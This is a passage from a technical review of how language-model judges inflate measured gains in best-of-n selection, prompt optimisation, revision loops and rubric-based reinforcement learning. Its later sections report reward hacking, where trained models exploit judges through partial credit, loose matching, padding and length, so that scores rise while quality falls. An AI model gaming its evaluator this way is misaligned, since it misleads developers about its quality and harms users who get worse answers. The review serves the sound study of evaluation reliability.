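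They report that small models with 1,024 drafts consistently beat larger models with one. Their figures support this when each model is compared with the next size up. But the 3-billion model stayed about 5 points below a single draft from the 32-billion model and 7 below one from the 72-billion model. With 50 segments, differences of a point or two mean little. Without selection, for example, the 7-billion model scored slightly below the one less than half its size.

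The automatic scores raise a question that the human ratings cannot answer. For the 72-billion model translating English to Chinese, the scores were:

| Drafts | XCOMET | ReMedy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.33 | 67.33 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 79.46 | 67.96 | 40.9 |
| 1,024 | 80.90 | 68.04 | 40.6 |

As the number of drafts increased from 8 to 1,024, XCOMET rose by another 1.44 points, while ReMedy, another neural metric, hardly changed and BLEU returned to its starting value. XCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as CometKiwi, which was used to select the drafts, so its continued rise could come from errors the two share. It could also reflect improvements that ReMedy and BLEU don't measure. Annotators rated only the outputs for 1 and 1,024 drafts, so their ratings can't show whether going from 8 to 1,024 helped readers.

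In English-to-Icelandic translation, the held-out neural metrics failed completely. Qwen2.5 is weak in Icelandic, and its translations often slipped into other languages, including Chinese. As the number of drafts grew, every neural metric rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++, another overlap measure, dropped sharply for all but the largest model. The drop in word overlap does indicate worse translations here, because paraphrasing can't explain text in the wrong language. CometKiwi gave one nearly meaningless draft 0.298, and selection from four drafts replaced it with another nearly meaningless one that scored 0.311.

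Human annotators did not rate the Icelandic translations, but the case is a good example of the exploit described in the theory section, where the selecting metric and the held-out metrics all overrate the same kind of bad output. Adding more neural metrics to the evaluation would have made the false result look more reliable.

### Agreement across a dataset and within one prompt

As the theory section showed, a judge can agree well with reference scores over a mixed dataset and still rank the drafts of one prompt poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured language model judges' agreement with reference scores on general chat requests, both over the whole dataset and within single prompts.

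The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers: two from the same Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as stand-ins for true quality. Because they are not fresh human ratings, the experiment tests ranking within a prompt more directly than it tests human preference.

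Across all answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. It fell because both sets of scores were low for some prompts and high for others, and these differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores.

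Landesberg expresses the result as recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge obtains:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice).

GPT-5 recovered 21 percent. It picked the best answer for 31.6 percent of prompts, when guessing among four gives about 25 percent.

Recovery describes only the true gain, but two other figures from the study allow a rough estimate of how much the judge's scores overstate it. In the selection formula, the true gain is the measured gain times the slope of a regression of quality on score. Landesberg reports a slope of 0.18 for the opposite regression, score on quality. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, 0.267², so the slope of quality on score is about 0.40. About 60 percent of any gain in GPT-5's own scores would then be inflation. The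 estimate assumes that the relationship is linear and that a point means the same on both scales.

Many of the judge's failures were ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67 percent of the time, which left the choice to chance. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking it which of the two answers was better reduced ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent. However, 500 of those pairs included one deliberately bad answer, which made the figures look better. In a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair under a fixed budget did worse than scoring each answer separately.

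Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The correlation within prompts was lower for every judge, not just GPT-5. But a strong judge can recover most of the possible gain, so the failure in the main test does not show a limit on selection itself. Which of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini ranks higher depends on the correlation used, although their recovery figures are close.

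The mix of answers in a validation set can make a weak judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the four ordinary answers. The contrast was sharper in a pilot with 24 prompts and several drafts from one model, where the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2 percent. The pilot used GPT-5.2 for its reference scores and is too small to give a reliable figure, but its set-up is closest to how developers use best-of-n.

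## Re-scoring the same outputs with a different judge model

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often check a gain by having a second language model score the saved baseline and improved outputs. This judge had no part in the loop, but it uses the same rubric. Any difference between the gains the two judges measure is the judge-specific inflation defined earlier, because only the judge has changed.

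The second judge needs to score both the baseline and the improved outputs. A strict judge may mark everything down by a point, so comparing its scores for the improved outputs with the loop judge's scores for the baseline could hide a real improvement. Both judges also need to score the same saved outputs. If the model writes new answers for the second judge, the gains may differ only because one batch happened to be better.

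A new judge can expose scoring errors that only one model or model family makes. In Wahi's production case, a judge from another developer might have shown that the stock phrases raised the scores given by only one model. But as the theory section showed, changing the judge cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out or remove errors that the judges share.

The second judge also has to be competent. A judge that scores almost at random will show almost no gain for any revision, so a gain that disappears under such a judge isn't evidence of inflation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for grading with rubrics and uses it to compare judges on 80 chatbot conversations. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference labels 60 percent of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 19 percent, no better than chance. A language model wrote both the conversations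 and the labels, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap between judges.

### Prompt optimisers under other judges

Several teams have re-scored the results of prompt optimisers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes one that runs a tournament between prompts. In each duel, a model answers the same questions using two different prompts, and a judge picks the better answers. The optimiser favours duels with uncertain outcomes and occasionally adds variations on the leading prompt.

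One test used MS MARCO, a collection of questions with reference answers. Llama 3.3 wrote the prompts, judged the duels and gave the final scores, from 1 to 5. It looked for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity in both the duels and the final scoring, though only the final scoring included the reference answer. To check for circularity, Wu and colleagues drew ten prompts from their optimiser and ten from a rival method, SPO. Four other judges then scored the saved outputs for one type of question:

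| Judge | Duel Optimizer | SPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (loop judge) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

Every judge scored the Duel Optimizer ahead. Its average lead under the four new judges was 0.15 points, close to the 0.18 under Llama, although the lead was half as large under Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

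These figures can't show how much tuning inflates scores, because SPO also tunes its prompts against a language model judge. If both methods exploited Llama's errors equally, both scores would rise by the same amount and the lead over SPO would not change. Measuring the inflation would require an untuned prompt as the baseline.

Wu and colleagues compare tuned and untuned prompts on multiple-choice tasks, where accuracy doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. On puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 76.6 percent without special instructions to 94.2 percent with the prompt that won the most duels. On logic puzzles with seven objects, it fell from 73.9 to 71.1 percent. Tuning against a judge can thus bring real gains, but they depend on how well the judge knows the subject. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry question, Llama chose the correct one only 59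 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Ten volunteers also compared 20 pairs of MS MARCO answers on the same four criteria, without knowing which optimiser was used for each answer. Their preferences broadly agreed with Llama's scores.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) re-scored an untuned baseline. They tuned the instructions of an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes cited reports. Each report received a score from 0 to 1 for its citations, based on whether the links worked, the sources were relevant and supported the claims, and the numbering was in order. A report with a wrong answer scored zero. The agent, the optimiser and the judges all ran on OpenAI models.

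The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the winning prompt, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. More than half of the gain therefore disappeared even with the same judge. Lumer and colleagues attribute most of this loss to luck in selecting the prompt on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge.

They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 re-score 12 of the new tasks. The gain on those tasks was 0.069 with OpenAI's judges and 0.129 with Claude, so the estimated judge-specific inflation was negative. Gains on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the main test, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.09 for an average over 12 tasks. With that much error, even the gain Claude measured is too small to establish that there was a gain. The test gives no sign of inflation from the shared model family, but it could easily have missed a moderate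 amount.

One of the researchers also labelled a sample of citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The OpenAI judge and Claude each agreed with the researcher on whether the source supported the claim for 80 percent of 45 citations. In seven of its nine disagreements, the OpenAI judge accepted a source that the researcher had rejected. This leniency inflates a gain only if the tuned prompt leads to more citations that the judge wrongly accepts.

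The winning prompt's useful rules are to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. Most of these match something the score measures. In a smaller experiment with two runs per condition, Lumer and colleagues replaced the optimiser's item-by-item feedback with a single number, and the average gain on new topics fell from 0.075 to −0.021. The optimiser evidently needed the breakdown to find rules that worked. Better citations help readers, but the score that both Claude and the OpenAI judges applied doesn't measure how thorough or readable a report is.

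### Lenient and strict judges

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, exchanged judges in both directions. They tuned prompts for answering questions from Swiss law examinations, using either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. Both judges applied the same grading instructions. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100, on 2,541 new questions:

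| Model answering | Tuned with lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned with lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned with strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned with strict judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |
| Average | 5.73 | 6.66 | 4.22 | 3.07 |

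Prompts tuned with the strict judge lost about a quarter of their average gain under the lenient one, and the gain shrank for all four models. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge had a slightly larger average gain under the strict one, but only because the gain rose sharply for two models, while it shrank for the other two.

The strict judge also spreads its scores more widely, which makes gains in its raw points look larger. In standard deviations (estimated from the paper's standard errors), prompts tuned with the lenient judge gain 0.25 under either judge, while prompts tuned with the strict judge gain 0.16 under the strict judge and 0.13 under the lenient one. The prompts tuned with the lenient judge still transferred better, but their advantage is smaller than it is in raw points.

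Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' feedback. The strict judge mostly criticized what answers contained, which led to narrow prohibitions, such as a warning not to stray from one article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general plans for structuring an answer. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two judges can't establish it, because they also differ in size, developer and much else. The lenient judge also comes from the same family as two of the answering models.

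The two judges could also share errors. The researchers reviewed ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. Every new answer was also longer than the original, and the judges did not penalise the extra length. Without blind grading by lawyers, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from better legal content and how much from a shared bias towards longer answers.

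Elganayni and colleagues also tuned a prompt for one model against the lowest score from a panel of judges. The tuned prompt gained only 0.79 points under the panel's own scoring and 0.99 under the lenient judge, and it lost 0.78 under the strict one. They blame conflicting feedback from the judges, which made the panel harder to learn from than a single judge, though a panel may also be harder to exploit.

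### Rubric-guided revision with another grader

The *Autorubric* paper includes a critique-and-revise loop that works on an agent's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers, and Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. The program turned the failures into feedback, and Gemini rewrote Llama's instructions accordingly. Instructions curated by an expert served as a comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch later repeated the grading with GPT-5.4-mini:

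| Instructions for the reviewer | Score from Gemini-3-Flash | Score from GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Revised by the loop | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Curated by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gain from revision fell from 0.38 with Gemini as the judge to 0.16 with GPT-5.4-mini, but not all of that drop can be called inflation, partly because Llama wrote new reviews for the second judge. The advantage of the expert's instructions over the vague line also shrank, from 0.35 to 0.20, although the loop had not fitted those instructions to Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini therefore seems to score good and bad reviews closer together. The gain from revision shrank by about 0.07 more than the expert's advantage did. That extra drop could come from fitting Gemini, but with only ten papers it could also be chance. Other developers could make the same comparison by including some good outputs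 that their loop never touched and checking whether the advantage of those outputs shrinks as much.

Using GPT-5.4 instead of Gemini to revise the instructions gave almost the same score, 0.86, with Gemini still grading. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that this doesn't rule out self-preference, because the two revisers worked from separately sampled feedback. They also say the experiment doesn't test overfitting to the rubric, because that would require grading with a changed rubric. Even under the original rubric, the share of reviews that met the conciseness criterion fell from 100 to 50 percent after the revision, and Llama still made up details in 40 to 60 percent of its reviews.

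The paper also reports a training experiment that raised scores by 0.039 with Gemini as judge and by 0.023 with GPT-5.4-mini, which again scored new answers. The trained model scored 0.795 with both judges, so the gain was smaller under GPT-5.4-mini only because the untrained model scored higher there. A re-scoring therefore has to include the baseline.

### How independent a second model is

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so a judge from another company may have acquired some of the loop judge's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on a related model's output. They trained small "student" models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The same three models then judged which of two students gave the better answers.

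The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. Suppose its own teacher prefers it in 60 percent of cases and the other teacher in 40 percent. The average is 50 percent, and its own teacher's figure is 20 percent above that. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

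| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| They belong to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| They belong to the same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Replacing the judge used in the loop with another model from the same series may therefore leave some of the bias in place. The high scores for inherited preferences are more troubling, because they persisted through two rounds of training. Companies rarely disclose what they trained their models on, so an evaluator can't easily rule out that two judges with different names are related in this way.

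A leakage score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are independent either. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were paired with each other, leakage was only −0.1 and 1.7 percent for the two kinds of student. When they were paired with Gemini, it was between 16 and 28 percent. The near-zero scores may arise because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences, so that each favours the other's student as much as its own. If so, GPT-4o would be a poor held-out judge for a loop guided by Llama 3.3, a pairing that appears in the Duel Optimizer table.

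Style accounts for part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style of the answers before judging, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges were close to chance at recognising answers from their own student models, so a judge can favour a related model's answers without being able to recognise them.

The risk seems smaller for pipelines that only revise or select outputs. When Li and colleagues put four of a teacher's answers into the student's prompt instead of training on them, the leakage score was −2.7 percent. But four examples influence a model less than a judge's criticism passed on round after round, so this result does not rule out the risk in loops that do this.

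### Self-preference on yes/no criteria

In many pipelines, the judge is the same model that wrote the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers even on criteria a program can check. Twelve models wrote answers and judged one another's. Some criteria came from simple instructions, such as using no commas, and others from 5,685 tests of whether code works.

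The study looked at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. It then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The results for six of the judges, including some on HealthBench's medical criteria, were:

| Judge | Simple instructions | Code tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
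| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. On code, most were significantly above 1. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97 percent correct overall, so it can't have passed much faulty code from other models. Dividing by such a small rate easily gives a large ratio, which makes GPT-5's ratio of 20 less alarming.

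A strong model's mistakes may also be hard for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often all twelve judges had assessed it correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. They conclude that self-preference persists at every level of difficulty for most of the strong models. But gpt-oss-120b's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 and 1.98 in the two hardest groups, neither significantly above 1, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent self-preference.

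No program can check the criteria in HealthBench, so the study used a majority vote of five judge models from different families as its reference. The study adjusted for general leniency and found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, while Llama 4 Maverick underrated its own by 0.2.

When GPT-5 revises and judges its own draft, both versions get the bonus it gives its own writing, so most of that bonus cancels out of the gain. When GPT-5 rewrites and judges another model's draft, only the new version gets the bonus. GPT-5 overrated Llama 4 Scout's HealthBench answers by 0.7 points, so replacing them with its own answers would inflate the gain by about 3.9 points.

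On the simple instructions, a majority vote of the five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A panel also needs good judges. In a test from the *Autorubric* paper, a vote of three models from different families agreed with the reference labels 57 percent of the time, less often than the best of the three did alone.

### Whether self-preference is an artifact

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many studies mistake uncertainty for self-preference. These studies have a judge choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one, and treat a vote for its own as a sign of bias. But a judge that got the question wrong may not know which answer is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own answer about half the time without favouring it.

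Their remedy is to replace the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its original vote was not self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier experiments totaling 37,448 questions. On average, it removed 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and only 51 percent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

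The control removed nearly all of the average self-preference in mathematics and about two-thirds of it on a test of truthfulness. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B's self-preference fell from 30.6 percent to −5.1 percent, but Qwen2.5 72B's was still 20.0 percent, down from 54.1 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of the eleven models still significantly favoured their own wrong answers.

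The difference in task could explain much of the disagreement with Pombal and colleagues. Roytburg and colleagues studied choices between two answers, where an unsure judge has to pick one and will often pick its own by chance. A judge that marks one criterion at a time doesn't have to choose between answers. The ratio in the rubric study already compares the judge's own failures with other models' failures, but those failures may come from different questions, and grouping by difficulty only partly corrects for this. Matching failures question by question on yes/no criteria would show how much of GPT-5's ratio is self-preference.

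Self-preference also varies with the kind of criterion. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, and it was relatively low for following instructions. A vague rubric leaves more room for a judge's biases. Yet the highest ratios came from code tests, which have definite answers. A judge can easily check whether a text contains a comma, but it has to work out what a program will do, and it may repeat the reasoning that produced the fault. Self-preference may therefore depend on how easily the judge can verify a criterion as well as on whether the criterion is objective.

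To someone measuring a gain, the cause of an inflated score matters mainly because it determines the remedy. If GPT-5 passes its own faulty code because it repeats the same mistake when judging, the score is wrong even without favouritism, and a judge that makes different mistakes can correct it. If the fault is hard for every model to detect, changing the judge will not help, and the evaluator has to run the code or ask a person.

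## Training against a rubric, then judging with and without it

An evaluator has to judge answers without the rubric to measure how much of a gain depends on it. The fullest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have trained models against rubric scores and then had strong judges compare the answers both with the rubric and without it.

Training against a rubric, like putting the rubric in a critique prompt, pushes towards answers that a judge credits with meeting more criteria. But a revision loop may collect verdicts on only two or three drafts, while a training run collects them on hundreds of thousands of answers and reinforces whatever raised the score. Training is therefore likely to find any weakness in the rubric or the judge. The result shows what a revision loop could drift towards, but not how far two rounds would take it.

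### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for an answer from a judge's yes/no verdict on each criterion:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose the fever checklist has nine desirable items with a weight of 1 each and one undesirable item, recommending aspirin, with a weight of 2. Aspirin is dangerous for young children. An answer that covers seven items and doesn't recommend aspirin scores (7 + 2)/11, or 0.82. An answer that covers all nine items but recommends aspirin gets the same score, because easy points can make up for a serious fault in a weighted sum.

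At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt without seeing the rubric. The judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

### The same rubric with different judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers during training, and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

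Every 25 steps, the team listed the criteria that the loop judge had started crediting since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

| Field | Loop judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
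| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge used in training, the reward it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The growing gap is inflation specific to that judge. Versions of the trained model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

The exploitation rate can rise because the model exploits more of the judge's errors, or because real improvements become rarer and errors make up a larger share of the new credits. In either case, a rising score from the loop judge is no longer good evidence of progress.

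Counting only unanimous rejections keeps the rate conservative, but some of the 15 to 21 percent may still be the panel's errors. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical experts, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a measure of agreement with the experts that gives passes and fails equal weight. On the same measure, gpt-oss-120b did about as well, at 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

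Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. Applied to the fever checklist, the errors would look like this:

- **Partial credit (36 percent):** the criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. An answer names three warning signs and explains none, but passes a criterion that requires an explanation of each.
- **Unstated content (35 percent):** the judge credits something that the answer only implies. An answer advises against aspirin and passes a criterion that also requires the reason.
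- **Loose matching (29 percent):** the judge accepts a related claim in place of the required one. An answer says that the dose depends on the child's age and passes a criterion about weight.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A stronger judge can therefore make fewer of these errors without eliminating any one kind.

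Running three expensive judges at every check is often impractical, so the team also proposes a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, sample answers, and calculate how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it.

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric the way it would with it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the loop judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training. But this assumes that writing to the rubric is the goal, so the gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric.

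The same experiment shows a limit to the comparison with critique prompts. In medicine, the untrained model earned an average reward of 0.75 from the panel with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with GPT-4o-mini raised the 0.25 to 0.38 at best. A model can satisfy a rubric far more quickly by reading it than by learning from scores, so a critique prompt can push an answer further towards the rubric than training does, even though training is a more thorough search for the judge's errors. The study did not have judges compare the overall quality of the rubric-guided answers with that of ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether the rubric-guided answers have the faults that training produced.

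### The same answers without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues next kept the panel of three judges but removed the rubric. They compared the original model with the final medical model trained under gpt-oss-120b, on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it.

Both methods produced a majority winner for 432 prompts. On 304 of them, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The reverse happened on eight.

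The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel measured a gain with the rubric, but ratings made without it showed a loss. If those rubric-free ratings are right, the rubric inflated the result by more than the entire measured gain.

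Using a better judge in the training loop reduced the loss of quality. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 after training with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose prompts and physician-written criteria were not used in training. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 there. Among the 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the rubric-free judges preferred the original model on 57 percent.

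### Why rubrics reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem is what rubrics mostly reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent went to being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way the answer could mislead.

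Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This evidence is correlational, because everything the model learned changed together during the same run. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer and contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims did not rise. To show that the rubric's balance caused the decline, the team would have had to change that balance and train again.

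*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a change in how the reward combines the criteria, but not in what they cover. A Qwen3-4B model trained on medical rubrics lost more than half of its score for appropriate advice on separate physician-written criteria. Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not restore the score. About a third of the loss disappeared when the reward counted a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, with the wording of the criteria unchanged. Adding up separate points was therefore part of the cause, and length alone does not explain the decline.

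The paper also reports a test that comes close to a single round of revision. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | about +1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
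| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

If the effects are additive, a reviser that edits to raise the score could, even without training, delete the most important advice, name one more item and still gain about six points.

### Whether a rubric-free judge is a fair standard

The rubric-free judges in the medical test in effect applied a short general rubric, which penalised much of what the training rubric rewarded. Their prompt defined the five qualities in the table and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale counted errors per answer, so an answer with three times as many claims would lose marks even if each claim was equally reliable. Some readers might prefer the fuller answer.

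Language model judges also have preferences that aren't in their prompts. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that judges comparing pairs of answers are biased by length and position. A bias toward longer answers would have helped the trained models here, so the judges' preference for the original model's shorter answers in medicine is more convincing.

But the choice of judge can decide the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared trained and untrained models without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained one:

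| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On science, a developer who used only one of these judges could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they used. On writing, both judges almost always chose the trained model, which may reflect a real improvement or a shared preference for a certain style. Agreement between models is weak evidence about writing quality, because GPT-4o did worse than chance at predicting which prose people preferred when Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it.

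Some evidence from expert rankings supports judging without a rubric. According to *SoK*, one study found that a GPT-5.4 grader matched attorneys' ranking of legal answers better when it compared the answers in pairs than when it scored them against a rubric. But the improvement may come from comparing answers side by side rather than from dropping the rubric, since the two methods differ in both respects.

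In the medical reversal, experts checked how well the panel judged single criteria, but nobody asked physicians which of the two models gave better answers overall. The reversal shows that using a rubric can determine which model wins, but it doesn't prove that the original model was better by the exact margin the rubric-free judges reported.

### Training on a changing subset of criteria

One possible remedy is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. Generated rubrics can encourage such phrases. For example, one of the medical rubrics, for a question about the usual age for a childhood elbow injury, requires the exact words "ligament laxity".

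GPT-4o-mini was the judge in the training loop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the held-out judge. Every 20 steps, both scored answers to new prompts with different rubrics. The team tracked Claude's score, the gap between the two judges, and "overclaim", the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected. In ordinary training on medical rubrics, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising.

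| Training of the 8-billion model | Claude's score at its peak | Claude's score, steps 400–600 | Overclaim, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, half left out | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600 in science, Claude's score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better science model than late training with dropout did, but finding the peak would have required a held-out judge. In medicine, leaving out 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than leaving out none.

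Most of these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one dropout setting, for a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. The first run scored 26.2 percent, the second 23.1 percent, and ordinary training 23.2 percent. The first run's 3.0-point gain over ordinary training, the largest medical gain in the paper, was therefore not reproduced. The gains in science are mostly larger, but nobody has reported repeat runs for them.

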